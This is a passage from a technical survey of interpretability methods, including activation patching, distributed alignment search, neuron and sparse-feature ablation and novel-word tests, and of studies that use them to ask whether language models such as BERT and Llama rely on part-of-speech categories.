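This is indirect evidence that part of speech matters to BERT, because its later layers respond to different number directions at the two positions. But the positions also differ in grammatical role, and only one is masked, so the result doesn't show which of these differences BERT relies on.

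### Copying a value from another sentence

Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, takes the replacement value from a real sentence. The researcher runs the model on a source sentence and saves the vector at some layer and position. They then run the model on a base sentence, insert the saved vector at the corresponding point, and compute the remaining layers as usual.

*Mission* (2024) applied this to subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 models trained on natural and artificial agreement patterns. Exchanging vectors at the relevant words switched the predicted agreement. For the most natural pattern, this worked nearly 100% of the time after about 1,500 training steps.

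Researchers can also patch a single neuron. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) gives a neuron the value it has when the subject is switched from singular to plural or the reverse, then measures the relative change in the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to that of the right form. If that ratio rose from 0.10 to 0.15, the effect would be 0.5.

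A whole vector contains much more than the category, so inserting it changes everything else at that position too. The following example, with invented numbers, compares copying a whole vector with copying only the category. The base sentence begins "Mary thinks that these pants suit", where "suit" is a verb, and the source sentence begins "Mary thinks that this pants suit", where "suit" is a noun.

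The model computes a category value c, which is −1 for a verb and +1 for a noun, and a summary n of the neighbouring words. As before, it gives "me" the score s = 2n − 3c. But this time it mixes the two values together in the vector

c · (0.6, 0.8) + n · (0.8, −0.6).

Let n be 0.5 in the base and 1 in the source. The vectors at "suit" are then (−0.2, −1.1) and (1.4, 0.2).

| Copied from the source | Edited vector | Probability of "me" |
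|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.2, −1.1) | 0.98 |
| Whole vector | (1.4, 0.2) | 0.27 |
| First number only | (1.4, −1.1) | 0.98 |
| Second number only | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.34 |
| Component along (0.6, 0.8) | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.12 |

Only the last edit changes the category and nothing else. Copying the whole vector also brings in the source's value of n, which favours "me" and hides part of the effect. Copying either number alone mixes the two properties. In a real experiment, "these" and "this" also differ in grammatical number, so the researcher would need other sentence pairs to rule out that difference as the cause.

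### Learning which part to copy

In a real model, we don't know in advance which direction encodes the category. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the direction by training on swaps. For parts of speech, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Write the hypothesis as a simple algorithm, for example "identify the word's category, then choose a continuation that fits it". The algorithm predicts what should happen to the output if the category changes.
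2. Rotate each vector with a matrix Q, and reserve the first k coordinates of Qh for the category. The remaining coordinates hold everything else.
3. Replace the base's first k coordinates with those of the source, then rotate back. If D is a matrix that keeps those coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the edited vector is h′ = Qᵀ((I − D)Qh_base + DQh_source).
4. Run the later layers on h′, and adjust Q by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
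5. Test the finished Q on new pairs of sentences.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how well the model's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). A perfect score means that every tested intervention has the same effect in both. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) chooses k, the number of coordinates to swap, by training with several values and keeping the best. Boundless DAS, a later version of DAS from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k along with the rotation.

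AlterRep uses INLP to find directions that predict the property, whether or not the model uses them, while DAS searches for directions that change the output in the expected way. DAS is therefore better at finding effective edits, but a successful edit is less surprising because DAS selects directions for that effect.

### When a swap works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can have the expected effect by activating a "dormant parallel pathway", which the model doesn't normally use for the property. Suppose a vector contains two numbers, d and r. The number d stores the category, −1 for a verb and +1 for a noun, but no later layer uses it. The number r affects the output through s = 1 − 3r, but it is 0 for every noun and verb. The category therefore has no effect on the output.

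Swapping the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) between a verb, (−1, 0), and a noun, (1, 0), changes the verb vector to (0, 1). The value of r is now 1, although it was 0 in both original vectors, and the probability of "me" falls from 0.73 to 0.12. This drop looks exactly like the result of a successful change of category, so DAS could learn the diagonal direction.

Makelov and colleagues conclude that subspace patching needs additional evidence, not that it is unsuitable for studying models. A direction that includes an unused number can still be part of a correct explanation. If r also stored the category, the verb would be (−1, −1) and the noun (1, 1), and the same diagonal swap would turn one into the other exactly. To check whether this is the case, the researcher can swap only r, the part that the model reads. The effect remains only if r stores the category. This check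 is simplest at the last layer, because at earlier layers, the nonlinear layers that follow make it hard to tell which part of a vector the model reads.

A more general objection is that a researcher could match a network to an algorithm using a nonlinear map instead of the rotation Q. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. Such a map can rearrange the vectors so that each swap yields a vector that produces the required output, whatever the network normally computes. A model that had only memorised word combinations could then appear to use parts of speech.

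Restricting the map to rotations prevents this, but the result then depends on the assumption that the model stores the category linearly. Without this restriction, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. The dispute over strong and restricted probes raised much the same problem.

Even a perfect score with a linear map may not identify the right property. In *Finding Alignments*, DAS found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable recording whether one word's meaning entails another's, but on closer examination the researchers could break it down into representations of the individual words. A part-of-speech swap could fail in the same way. If the base word is "eat" and the source word is "dog", copying the identity of "dog" also gives the model a noun. Swaps between the noun and verb uses of one word avoid this, and a subspace learned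 from "suit" should then also work for words that weren't in the training pairs.

### Properties that vary by degree

Most replacement methods switch between a few fixed values. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) extended replacement to a continuous variable, verb bias, which is the degree to which a verb favours the prepositional structure ("gave a book to her") over the double-object structure ("gave her a book"). For each of 22 verbs, they measured bias as the average share of probability that the model gave to the prepositional version, on a scale from 0 to 1.

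They tested Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters using structural priming, the tendency to repeat a recently used sentence structure. They ran a model on several sentences with the same verb and structure, recorded its vector at the final verb, and averaged this vector over ten such runs. They then added the average to the vector of a different verb in a new sentence. Adding it at layer 20 of the 40-layer Llama-2-13B shifted the model towards the earlier structure for all 22 verbs, but adding it at layer 10 often did not.

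To edit the bias, the researchers reduced the averaged vectors to 50 main components and fitted a regression to predict the bias from them. If β contains the regression weights, η is the current prediction and η* is the intended one, the smallest edit that reaches the target is

Δz = ((η* − η) / ‖β‖²) β.

Suppose β is (3, 4) and the regression works with log-odds. Changing a bias from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the log-odds from −1.39 to 1.39, so the edit is about (0.33, 0.44). The main experiment edited only the five components with the largest weights.

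Before the edit, vectors from verbs with a stronger prepositional bias made the prepositional structure more likely in the next sentence. Replacing each bias b with 1 − b reversed this relationship. When the researchers gave every verb the same bias, either 0 or 1, the differences between verbs almost disappeared. The output therefore varied with the degree of the inserted bias, which is more informative than a single change from one class to another.

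The evidence is weaker for the early layers. The 2,200 vectors had only 22 different bias values, so the regression could have learned to recognise individual verbs. Zhou and colleagues checked this by predicting the bias of verbs left out of the fit. The predictions correlated only weakly with the true values up to layer 7, but the correlation rose to about 0.8 around layer 10. The effect of edits at layer 5 may therefore depend on verb identity rather than a general representation of bias. The researchers also added the edited vectors to the model, so the experiment shows more directly how Llama responds to such additions than how it processes ordinary text.

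### Replacing part of speech itself

Most of these studies change number, clause structure or verb bias. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) comes closer to changing part of speech. In models trained on formal languages, including a simplified English, the researchers found sparse features that correlated with adjectives, verbs and adverbs. They held these features at chosen values and examined the text the models generated. This had no causal effect with ordinary sparse features, but the effects were clear and predictable when the features were trained with an added causal term. For example, a verb in the simplified English can't directly follow another verb, so high values of the verb features should make another verb less likely.

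That result concerns a simplified language and features trained partly for their causal effect. A more direct test in a pretrained model would swap the noun and verb values of words like "suit" and check whether the model then predicts "me" where it had predicted "is", and vice versa. The method for verb bias suggests also changing the value gradually, since GPT-2 continues such ambiguous prompts as if the word were a verb only about 40% of the time. If the model stores this uncertainty as a matter of degree, moving the value towards "verb" in small steps should gradually raise the share of verb continuations.

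## Switching off neurons and sparse features

In ablation, a researcher fixes a neuron or sparse feature at one value for every input and records how the model's predictions change. Neurons are part of the model itself, while sparse features come from a second network trained on the model's vectors. The researcher doesn't have to find a direction first, as removal and replacement require.

"Neuron" has two meanings in this research. Some researchers mean one of the numbers in a representation, such as the 768 in each layer of BERT-base. Others mean a unit inside a layer's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 of these units each, or 458,752 in total.

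The fixed value is usually zero or the unit's average. Suppose a neuron is about 4.8 when the next word is a noun and 5.2 when it is a verb. Setting it to its average of 5.0 erases the distinction with a change of only 0.2. Setting it to zero also erases the distinction, but removes a constant of about 5 that later layers may rely on. Zero ablation can therefore do a lot of damage unrelated to nouns and verbs.

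### Neurons that help a probe

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked the neurons of BERT and three other models by how much a probe relied on them. For BERT, they joined the vectors from all layers, including the input embeddings, into one list of 9,984 numbers per word. They then trained a linear probe on Penn Treebank tags with the loss

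cross-entropy + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²,

where θ stands for the probe's weights. The first penalty pushes most weights to zero, and the second spreads weight across neurons that carry similar information. The neurons with the largest absolute weights for each tag came first in the ranking.

A new probe trained on the top 400 neurons scored 95.86%, compared with 96.04% for all 9,984. The accuracy gap between real and random tags grew from 14.5 to 31.7 points, so the smaller probe relied less on memorised words. The number of neurons needed varied by tag, with few for interjections and many for verbs.

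Durrani and colleagues also report an ablation study, but they ablated the probe's inputs rather than neurons in BERT. The probe scored 90.16% when they kept the top 20% of neurons and set the rest to zero, compared with 28.45% for a random 20% and 16.86% for the bottom 20%. These results confirm that the ranking reflects the probe's weights. They don't show that the other neurons lack part-of-speech information, because the probe wasn't retrained, and they don't test whether BERT uses any of the neurons.

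Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raised two objections to this approach. The first is that accuracy with the top neurons depends on the probe as well as the ranking. When they combined several rankings with two kinds of probe, one probe often did better with randomly chosen neurons than the other did with the top neurons from its own ranking, including in most of their part-of-speech tests. They attributed this result to memorisation, which works well for closed classes such as pronouns and determiners.

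Their second objection is that a neuron can help a probe without affecting the model's output. They compared two probe-based rankings with a simpler one that gives neuron i the score

r_i = Σ |q_i(z) − q_i(z′)|,

where q_i(z) is the neuron's average value for words with label z, and the sum covers all pairs of labels. In the two-number example used earlier to explain INLP, the best classifier has weights (2, −1). A ranking by weights therefore treats x₂ as half as important as x₁, although x₂ alone carries no information about the category. The differences between the class means are 2 and 0.

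Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top-ranked neurons in multilingual BERT and measured how this affected its predictions of grammatical properties in nine languages. The model used the top neurons from the ranking made without a probe more than those from the other two rankings, even though that ranking was not the best for probing. The neurons that encoded a property partly overlapped with those the model used. Since the researchers left every word visible, the test may partly reflect how BERT copies words.

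The simpler ranking doesn't establish use by itself either, since it would put the unused h₂ of the toy model first.

### Estimating a neuron's effect on the output

Attribution methods rank neurons by their effect on the model's output. Let m be a measure of the output, such as the probability of the word "me". The effect of ablating a neuron a is the value of m when a is set to zero, minus the original value of m. Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every neuron, so researchers estimate it from gradients. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all neurons.

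The simplest estimate of the effect of ablating a neuron multiplies the gradient by the change in the neuron's activation, but it can fail badly when the output is near its limit. Suppose the probability of "me" is 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), where a is the neuron's activation, and a is 3. Ablating the neuron sets a to 0 and lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of 0.50. The curve is almost flat at a = 3, so the estimated drop is only 0.015.

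Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between zero and the neuron's actual value. With ten points, at 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3, the estimated drop is 0.42, much closer to the true value.

### Part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) used integrated gradients to look for neurons in Llama-3-8B that influence the next word's part of speech. They took partial sentences from the British National Corpus and had another model complete each one ten times. They kept a sentence only if the original next word and the first words of all ten completions were the same part of speech. This left contexts that strongly favour a noun, a verb, an adjective or an adverb.

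They selected the neurons in three steps.

1. For each sentence, they kept the 5% of feed-forward neurons in each layer with the highest attribution scores, about 700 per layer.
2. In each layer, they took the 100 neurons that appeared most often in these lists for each category.
3. They used a chi-squared test to check whether each neuron's appearances matched the categories' shares of the dataset, and dropped the neurons that showed no significant difference.

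The layer counts in their results add up to 6,623 neurons after the second step and 5,228 after the third, which is 1.1% of all feed-forward neurons. The four lists of 100 contained an average of only 207 different neurons per layer, out of a possible 400, which means many neurons were influential for more than one category.

The chi-squared test is also lenient. The selection data contained 1,000 sentences for nouns, 1,000 for verbs, 250 for adjectives and 150 for adverbs. Suppose a neuron appears in the lists for 220, 170, 55 and 35 of them. In proportion to the dataset, we would expect 200, 200, 50 and 30, so

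χ² = 20²/200 + 30²/200 + 5²/50 + 5²/30 ≈ 7.83.

This neuron passes the threshold of 7.81, although it is influential before 22% of nouns and 17% of verbs. A neuron can therefore pass with only a slight preference for one category.

The researchers disabled all 5,228 neurons and counted how often the predicted word changed category, using 200 test sentences per category. They repeated the test with the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.

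| Category | Selected neurons (%) | Random neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| Verb | 46.3 | 4.5 |
| Adverb | 37.0 | 0.85 |
| Noun | 22.3 | 4.9 |
| Average | 41.2 | 3.6 |

Unlike Durrani and colleagues' ablation, this one changes the language model itself, and it has a large effect. But the selected neurons differ from the random ones in more than their relation to parts of speech. The first two steps select neurons that strongly influence the output, whereas most random neurons have little effect on any given prediction. Disabling thousands of the most influential neurons could disrupt Llama's predictions in general, which would often lead it to predict a word of the wrong category.

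A fairer control would use neurons that are equally influential but have no preference for a category. The 1,395 neurons that passed the first two steps but failed the third could serve this purpose. The researchers could compare the effect of disabling them with the effect of disabling 1,395 selected neurons of similar influence. If disabling the selected neurons still changed the category much more often, the difference would be hard to explain by general damage.

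Disabling the neurons for one category at a time would also help, because disabling all the selected neurons together can't show whether one category can be impaired without the others. The paper compares its results with studies of brain lesions, where the most convincing evidence comes from damage that impairs verbs but spares nouns in one patient and does the opposite in another.

As a second piece of evidence, Saki Norouzi and colleagues report that a linear classifier predicted the next word's category with 91% accuracy from a list of which selected neurons in the last layer had high attribution scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attribution scores come from the gradient of Llama's own prediction, so the classifier's input already depends on the word Llama was about to predict.

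Neurons chosen for one property can also serve another. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) switched off the neurons most relevant to gender stereotypes in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. The models also became much worse at factual gender, such as following "the woman" with "she". Neurons selected for nouns might also serve number or word frequency, so an ablation study has to measure the effects on these as well.

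### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the effect of ablating it difficult to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each of the language model's vectors x as a sum of directions, most of which are inactive on any one token:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v_i is a learned direction, called a sparse feature, and f_i is its activation. The vector b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the features do not reproduce. The activations are the output of a linear map of x, with negative values set to zero. Training minimizes the squared length of ε, usually plus a penalty on the total activation that keeps most activations at zero.

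There are far more features than neurons. An autoencoder for Llama-3-8B, for example, has 131,072 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

To ablate feature i, a researcher subtracts f_i v_i from x and leaves the rest of x, including ε, unchanged. Unlike INLP or LEACE, this changes only the tokens on which the feature is active. Zero is also an ordinary value for a sparse feature, so setting one to zero departs less from normal activations than zeroing a neuron can.

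### Groups of features for each part of speech

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* gives evidence that sparse features in Llama-3-8B don't match parts of speech one to one. Such a match would make it simple to test whether the model uses these categories. The researchers ran an English treebank with 17 tags through the model and took the sparse features at layer 30. For each tag, they trained a linear probe to separate its words from all others, then ranked the features by their positive weights. They counted how many top features were needed to cover 95% of the tag's words, where a word is covered if at least one of those features is active on it.

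Nouns needed 34 features, proper nouns 60 and adpositions 16. Together, the groups for all 17 tags contained 498 features, 12% of which belonged to more than one group. A classifier that used only these features identified the tags of new words with 89% accuracy. Replacing them with other, randomly chosen features lowered accuracy to 23%.

Several groups are typically active on the same word. The paper measures distinctiveness by dividing the rate at which a tag's own group is active on that tag's words by the sum of the rates for all 17 groups on those words. The score would be 1 if only the tag's own group were ever active, but it averaged 0.27. For nouns it was 0.34, which means that about three groups, including the noun group, were active on a typical noun. About ten groups were active on a typical interjection.

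Small groups of features don't necessarily indicate an abstract category either. Determiners come in few forms, so a handful of features for particular words could cover them. In test sentences where the determiner was always "the", its features didn't vary. The researchers therefore attribute the differences in group size mainly to how many forms each class has.

The accuracy of a probe on the sparse features is also weak evidence that they capture context. A probe on all of them scored 88%, the same as a probe on Llama's input embeddings, which don't vary with context. A probe on the original layer 30 vectors scored 92%. With a random tag assigned to each word type, the sparse-feature probe still scored 54%. The 34-point gap suggests that memorising words doesn't fully explain the 88%.

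These results all come from probing. The researchers didn't ablate any of the 498 features, and they say causal interventions are still needed to establish whether Llama uses them. In the formal-language experiments described earlier, ordinary sparse features correlated with parts of speech but had no causal effect, which is a reason for caution here.

Layer 30 would also be a poor place for the missing ablation experiment, because the tags describe the word Llama has just read and few layers remain in which that word's category could influence the next prediction. The groups at layer 15 contain a similar number of features (501), and ablating them would leave half of the network's layers to process the change.

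### Feature circuits for agreement

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of causal test on subject-verb agreement. They trained sparse autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M. For pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they measured the difference between the log probabilities of "is" and "are". They then used gradients to estimate how much this difference would change if a feature took its value from the other input, and selected the features with the largest estimated effects. These features and the connections between them form a circuit.

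To test a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average and computed

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full preference for the correct verb form. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough for most of the performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 for half. In the reverse test, ablating only a few of the features eliminated the model's ability to choose the right form, whereas the same effect took hundreds of neurons.

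The comparison with neurons somewhat favours the features, because some of the nodes are error terms, ε, each a whole vector rather than a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that removing the error terms from the main stream of vectors between layers severely disrupted the model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a sparse circuit captures most agreement behaviour in Pythia-1B. It also cites recent evidence that circuits made of feed-forward neurons can be as sparse as those made of features. *RelP* (2025) describes another way to estimate effects and applies it to the same Pythia-70M features, so the choice of estimation method is also unsettled.

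Marks and colleagues examined a circuit of 86 nodes for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detected the subject's number, others detected the start of the clause, and others promoted singular or plural verbs. This account is easy to follow but partial, because the circuit scored only 0.21.

Agreement circuits can't show whether the model uses part of speech, because "is" and "are" are both verbs. If a feature made every verb more likely by the same factor, the difference between the log probabilities of "is" and "are" would not change, so the method would not detect the feature. A version that tests for part of speech could compare "me" with "is" after "suit", in contexts where "suit" is a verb and in contexts where it is a noun.

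Features that work across languages could help distinguish grammatical categories from particular words. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) examined sparse features for properties such as past tense, masculine gender and accusative case in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23, a multilingual model. For most of these properties, several influential features were common to nearly all the languages that mark them. Such a feature is unlikely to stand for one particular word, so a noun feature that influenced predictions in many languages would be better evidence of an abstract category than one found only in English.

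### Features that merge or miss their category

A sparse feature may not match the property its label suggests. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes two ways this happens, and both are likely to affect parts of speech because parts of speech are very general properties.

The first is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on cases that have their own feature. For example, a determiner feature might be active on "this" and "every" but not on "the", if "the" has its own feature. Ablating the determiner feature would then miss "the", the most common determiner, so the test would underestimate how much the model depends on the category.

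The second is hedging, in which an autoencoder with too few features mixes correlated properties. In one of the paper's simulations, the autoencoder had a single feature, and property 2 could occur only with property 1. The feature should have pointed along property 1, but its direction was roughly (0.97, 0.24), so it also contained about a quarter as much of property 2.

Suppose a researcher ablates this feature on a token that has only property 1, so its vector is (1, 0) and the activation is 0.97. Subtracting 0.97 · (0.97, 0.24) leaves about (0.06, −0.24). The edit removes almost all of property 1, but it also introduces a negative amount of property 2, which the token never had. If property 1 were "noun" and property 2 "plural", ablating the noun feature would also disturb grammatical number.

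Widening the autoencoder reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. In autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell sharply with width but was still present at 65,536 features, the largest size tested. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two problems with nested autoencoders, in which the first features must also reproduce the vector by themselves. One of their tests measured how well a single feature could identify each of seven Penn Treebank tags, including determiners, plural nouns and personal pronouns. Across their measures, an intermediate weighting of the nested levels often worked better than either extreme, but they don't expect any single weighting to remove both problems.

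## Testing with new words and altered sentences

A model that has only memorised word combinations has none to rely on for a new word. An English speaker who hears "I saw a blick" knows that "blick" is a noun and can then say "we like the blick". Researchers can test whether a language model does the same by changing only the text it reads. The model still computes every vector in the normal way, which largely avoids the damage that removal and ablation can cause.

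### Learning a category from one sentence

In *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, Kim and Smolensky (2021) adapted an experiment on infants to test BERT-large. The infants heard made-up words in a few sentences, then heard new sentences that either respected or violated the words' categories. The BERT-large version has four steps.

1. Take two entries in BERT's vocabulary that never occurred in its training text, and treat them as new words, "blick" and "dax".
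2. Write one sentence for each that reveals its category, such as "A blick needs two people" for a noun and "She dax at the group" for a verb. The two sentences have the same length, with the new word in the same position.
3. Train BERT to fill these two blanks with the new words, changing only the new words' own vectors.
4. Present other sentences with a blank, such as "The colonel ___ us to a hotel", and check whether the new word of the right category is more probable than the other one.

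They used 100 test sentences per category in each comparison. The first column of results below gives their accuracies, and the second comes from a follow-up experiment in Misra and Kim's *Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023). Guessing would score 50%, and so would a model that always preferred the same new word.

| Categories compared | Learned from one sentence (%) | Placed among known words (%) |
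|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1 | 81 |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1 | 80 |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3 | 89 |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3 | 70 |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7 | 87 |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2 | 93 |

BERT did better than chance on every pair, but it learned slowly. It needed an average of 51 passes over the two sentences even with a learning rate of 5, though fine-tuning BERT normally uses a rate far below 0.001. Kim and Smolensky caution that success is necessary but not sufficient to show abstraction, because BERT might succeed by analogy with a single stored example.

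The training procedure makes this concern quite concrete. BERT uses the same vector for a word in its input and in its output layer, and here the new words occur only as answers, so BERT learns them only as output vectors. Let h_N be BERT's final vector at the noun blank in training, and h_V the one at the verb blank. With plain gradient descent, each step moves the output vector of "blick" towards h_N and away from h_V, and does the opposite for "dax". Leaving aside the starting values, the preference for "blick" over "dax" at a new blank with vector h is then

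α(h_N · h) − β(h_V · h),

where α and β are positive. (Kim and Smolensky used an optimiser that rescales the steps, so this is only approximately true of their experiment.) The new word's vector is little more than a record of one context. It works in other sentences because BERT's vectors for blanks that need a noun resemble one another. The test is therefore close to a linear probe with one training example per class, and it concerns the category of the word to be predicted.

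Misra and Kim tested whether a whole region of the vector space, rather than a single point, produces the right behaviour. They mapped the vectors of known words in two dimensions, using 500 unambiguous words per category. As BERT learned the new words, their vectors moved towards those of known words in the same category. Instead of training more new words, Misra and Kim then picked 20 random points per category from the regions of the map that known words occupy, converted them back into full vectors and used these as new words.

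This worked for every pair, and best for adjectives and adverbs, which BERT had found hard to tell apart after learning from one sentence. BERT handled new adverbs well once it had the right vectors, so its earlier weakness with adverbs came at least partly from failing to learn those vectors. The result also makes it unlikely that BERT relies on analogy with a single example, because many different points in the region work.

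The new-word test doesn't settle whether BERT has an abstract category. Misra and Kim themselves conclude that behaviour resembling abstraction can emerge from compressed storage of examples. The order in which a model learns doesn't seem to settle the question either. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) found that GPT-2 small shows behaviour typical of a whole word class earlier in training than behaviour specific to individual words, and they take this as evidence of abstraction. But *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) argues that models which store only examples can show the same order. The new-word test does rule out the narrower account that a model needs to have seen each word together with its neighbours.

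### Later models

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on Llama-3-8B with Kim and Smolensky's sentences, but without training any vectors for individual new words. They put one example sentence in the prompt, followed by a test sentence with the same made-up word. They compared the probability of the whole test sentence when the example used the word as a noun and when it used the word as a verb. The word looks the same in both cases, so the example is Llama's only evidence of its category.

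Llama chose correctly 64% of the time. After a training procedure called Minnow, in which the model practises writing new sentences with unfamiliar words, its accuracy rose to 83%, with a gain of at least 11 points on every pair of categories. During this training, Wang and colleagues changed only the vectors of two special tokens, one standing for the new word and one separating the sentences, so Llama must already have had the mechanism for carrying a category from one sentence to another. The lower score may partly reflect the prompt, which used "dax" everywhere, even where an English verb would need an ending, as in "She dax at the group".

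The Llama test also measures more than the BERT test, because the probability of the whole sentence depends both on how well the new word fits its context and on how well the later words fit the new word. The combined score doesn't separate the two, but a researcher could by adding up the probabilities before and after the new word separately.

Tests on models from 2026 concern finer distinctions. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 19 of 20 made-up adjectives of the "asleep" type, which can't normally stand before a noun, and all 20 ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash sorted made-up verbs into two classes of meaning without an error. But these models were giving explicit labels, and a model can label a word correctly without using the label when it predicts text. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental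 hypotheses from language models* (2024) uses a test closer to prediction, applying Kim and Smolensky's method to new verbs. A model reads each verb once in a sentence like "gave a book to her" or "gave her a book", and is then tested on whether it accepts the verb in the other structure.

Most of these scores compare just two candidates, and both could be very improbable. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) checks for this problem in a test of grammatical number. After learning vectors for the singular and plural of a made-up word, Qwen3-VL-2B usually produced the fitting form when it freely continued a handful of prompts. An equivalent test for parts of speech would check whether a model ever writes "the blick" when it continues text freely.

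### Nonsense with the right categories

Another design puts familiar words in sentences where their meanings don't help the model. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), which predates BERT, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues replaced each content word in treebank sentences with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They left determiners, prepositions and other function words unchanged, and excluded replacements that are often used as another part of speech.

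They then tested whether LSTMs trained on Wikipedia text gave a higher probability to "finds" than to "find" when at least three words separated the two items that have to agree. For comparison, they tested a model that stores counts of word sequences up to five words long, which implements the memorisation account on a small scale.

| Language | LSTM, original (%) | LSTM, nonsense (%) | Word-sequence model, nonsense (%) |
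|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

The word-sequence model did about as well on nonsense sentences as always choosing the more frequent form. The LSTMs lost between 7 and 14 points but stayed far ahead, so they had learned something that doesn't depend on the particular words. Italian speakers, who do have grammatical categories, also dropped on the same test, from 94.5% to 88.4%, so the LSTMs' loss doesn't measure how much of their success depended on memorised combinations. Random replacement also breaks rules other than those of category and number, for instance by giving an object to "stays", which doesn't normally take one.

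The English results, from only 41 original sentences, include an exception. For pairs of verbs joined by a conjunction, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when the sentences became nonsense. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the rise to ambiguous original sentences such as "if you have any questions or need", where the noun "needs" would also fit. The replacement words removed most of that ambiguity. Some of the apparent agreement errors may therefore have been reasonable guesses about the part of speech.

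The agreement test with nonsense sentences shows that part of speech and inflection, together with the function words, are enough to support agreement. It reveals little about how a model chooses between parts of speech, because the forms it compares, "find" and "finds", are both verbs. The same sentences could test part of speech more directly if the researcher measured the total probability the model gives to verbs at a position that needs one.

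### Made-up words and ablation

None of these tests locates the category inside the network. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) combined made-up words with ablation to find which neurons respond to sentence structure. They tested six models, from Qwen 2 (0.5 billion parameters) to Llama 3.1 (70 billion).

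The researchers wrote two kinds of grammar. Hierarchical grammars follow the phrase structure of a natural language, as in "a woman reads a chapter". Linear grammars follow positional rules that no human language is thought to have, such as inserting "doesn't" as the fifth word. Each prompt contained ten sentences labelled as correct or incorrect, and the model had to judge an eleventh. The researchers used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the answer, and kept the top 1% of neurons for each grammar.

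Hierarchical grammars shared many more of these neurons with one another than with linear grammars. Fixing the "hierarchical" neurons at their average values hurt judgements of hierarchical sentences more than fixing the same number of "linear" neurons did. Both sets strongly influence the output, unlike random neurons. The pattern was clearest for English and Italian in Llama 3.1, Mistral and the larger Qwen model, while Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen model showed no such selectivity.

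Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then replaced every English word with a made-up one, using the same substitute each time, to rule out a simple preference for familiar text. Accuracy fell closer to chance, but the hierarchical neurons found with real English overlapped strongly with those found with the made-up words. Ablating them also selectively harmed judgements of made-up hierarchical sentences, so the neurons don't depend on known words.

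It is less clear whether the models depend on parts of speech. The incorrect hierarchical sentences swap the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a", so the incorrect English examples end in "a" or "the". After ten labelled sentences, a model could reject any sentence that ends in a word it has seen at the end of the incorrect ones. This shortcut would work equally well with made-up words and doesn't require a category of determiner. It would be much harder to use if the incorrect sentences had a wrong word in the middle and the test sentences used determiners that don't appear in the labelled examples.

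### Editing one property of a real sentence

Sentences built from templates are easy to control but unlike ordinary text. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) instead edits real Spanish sentences, changing the gender or number of one noun and every word that must agree with it. For example, "el programador talentoso" (the talented male programmer) becomes "la programadora talentosa". A program makes these edits using the sentence's syntax tree. A native speaker checked 100 of them and judged 73 correct.

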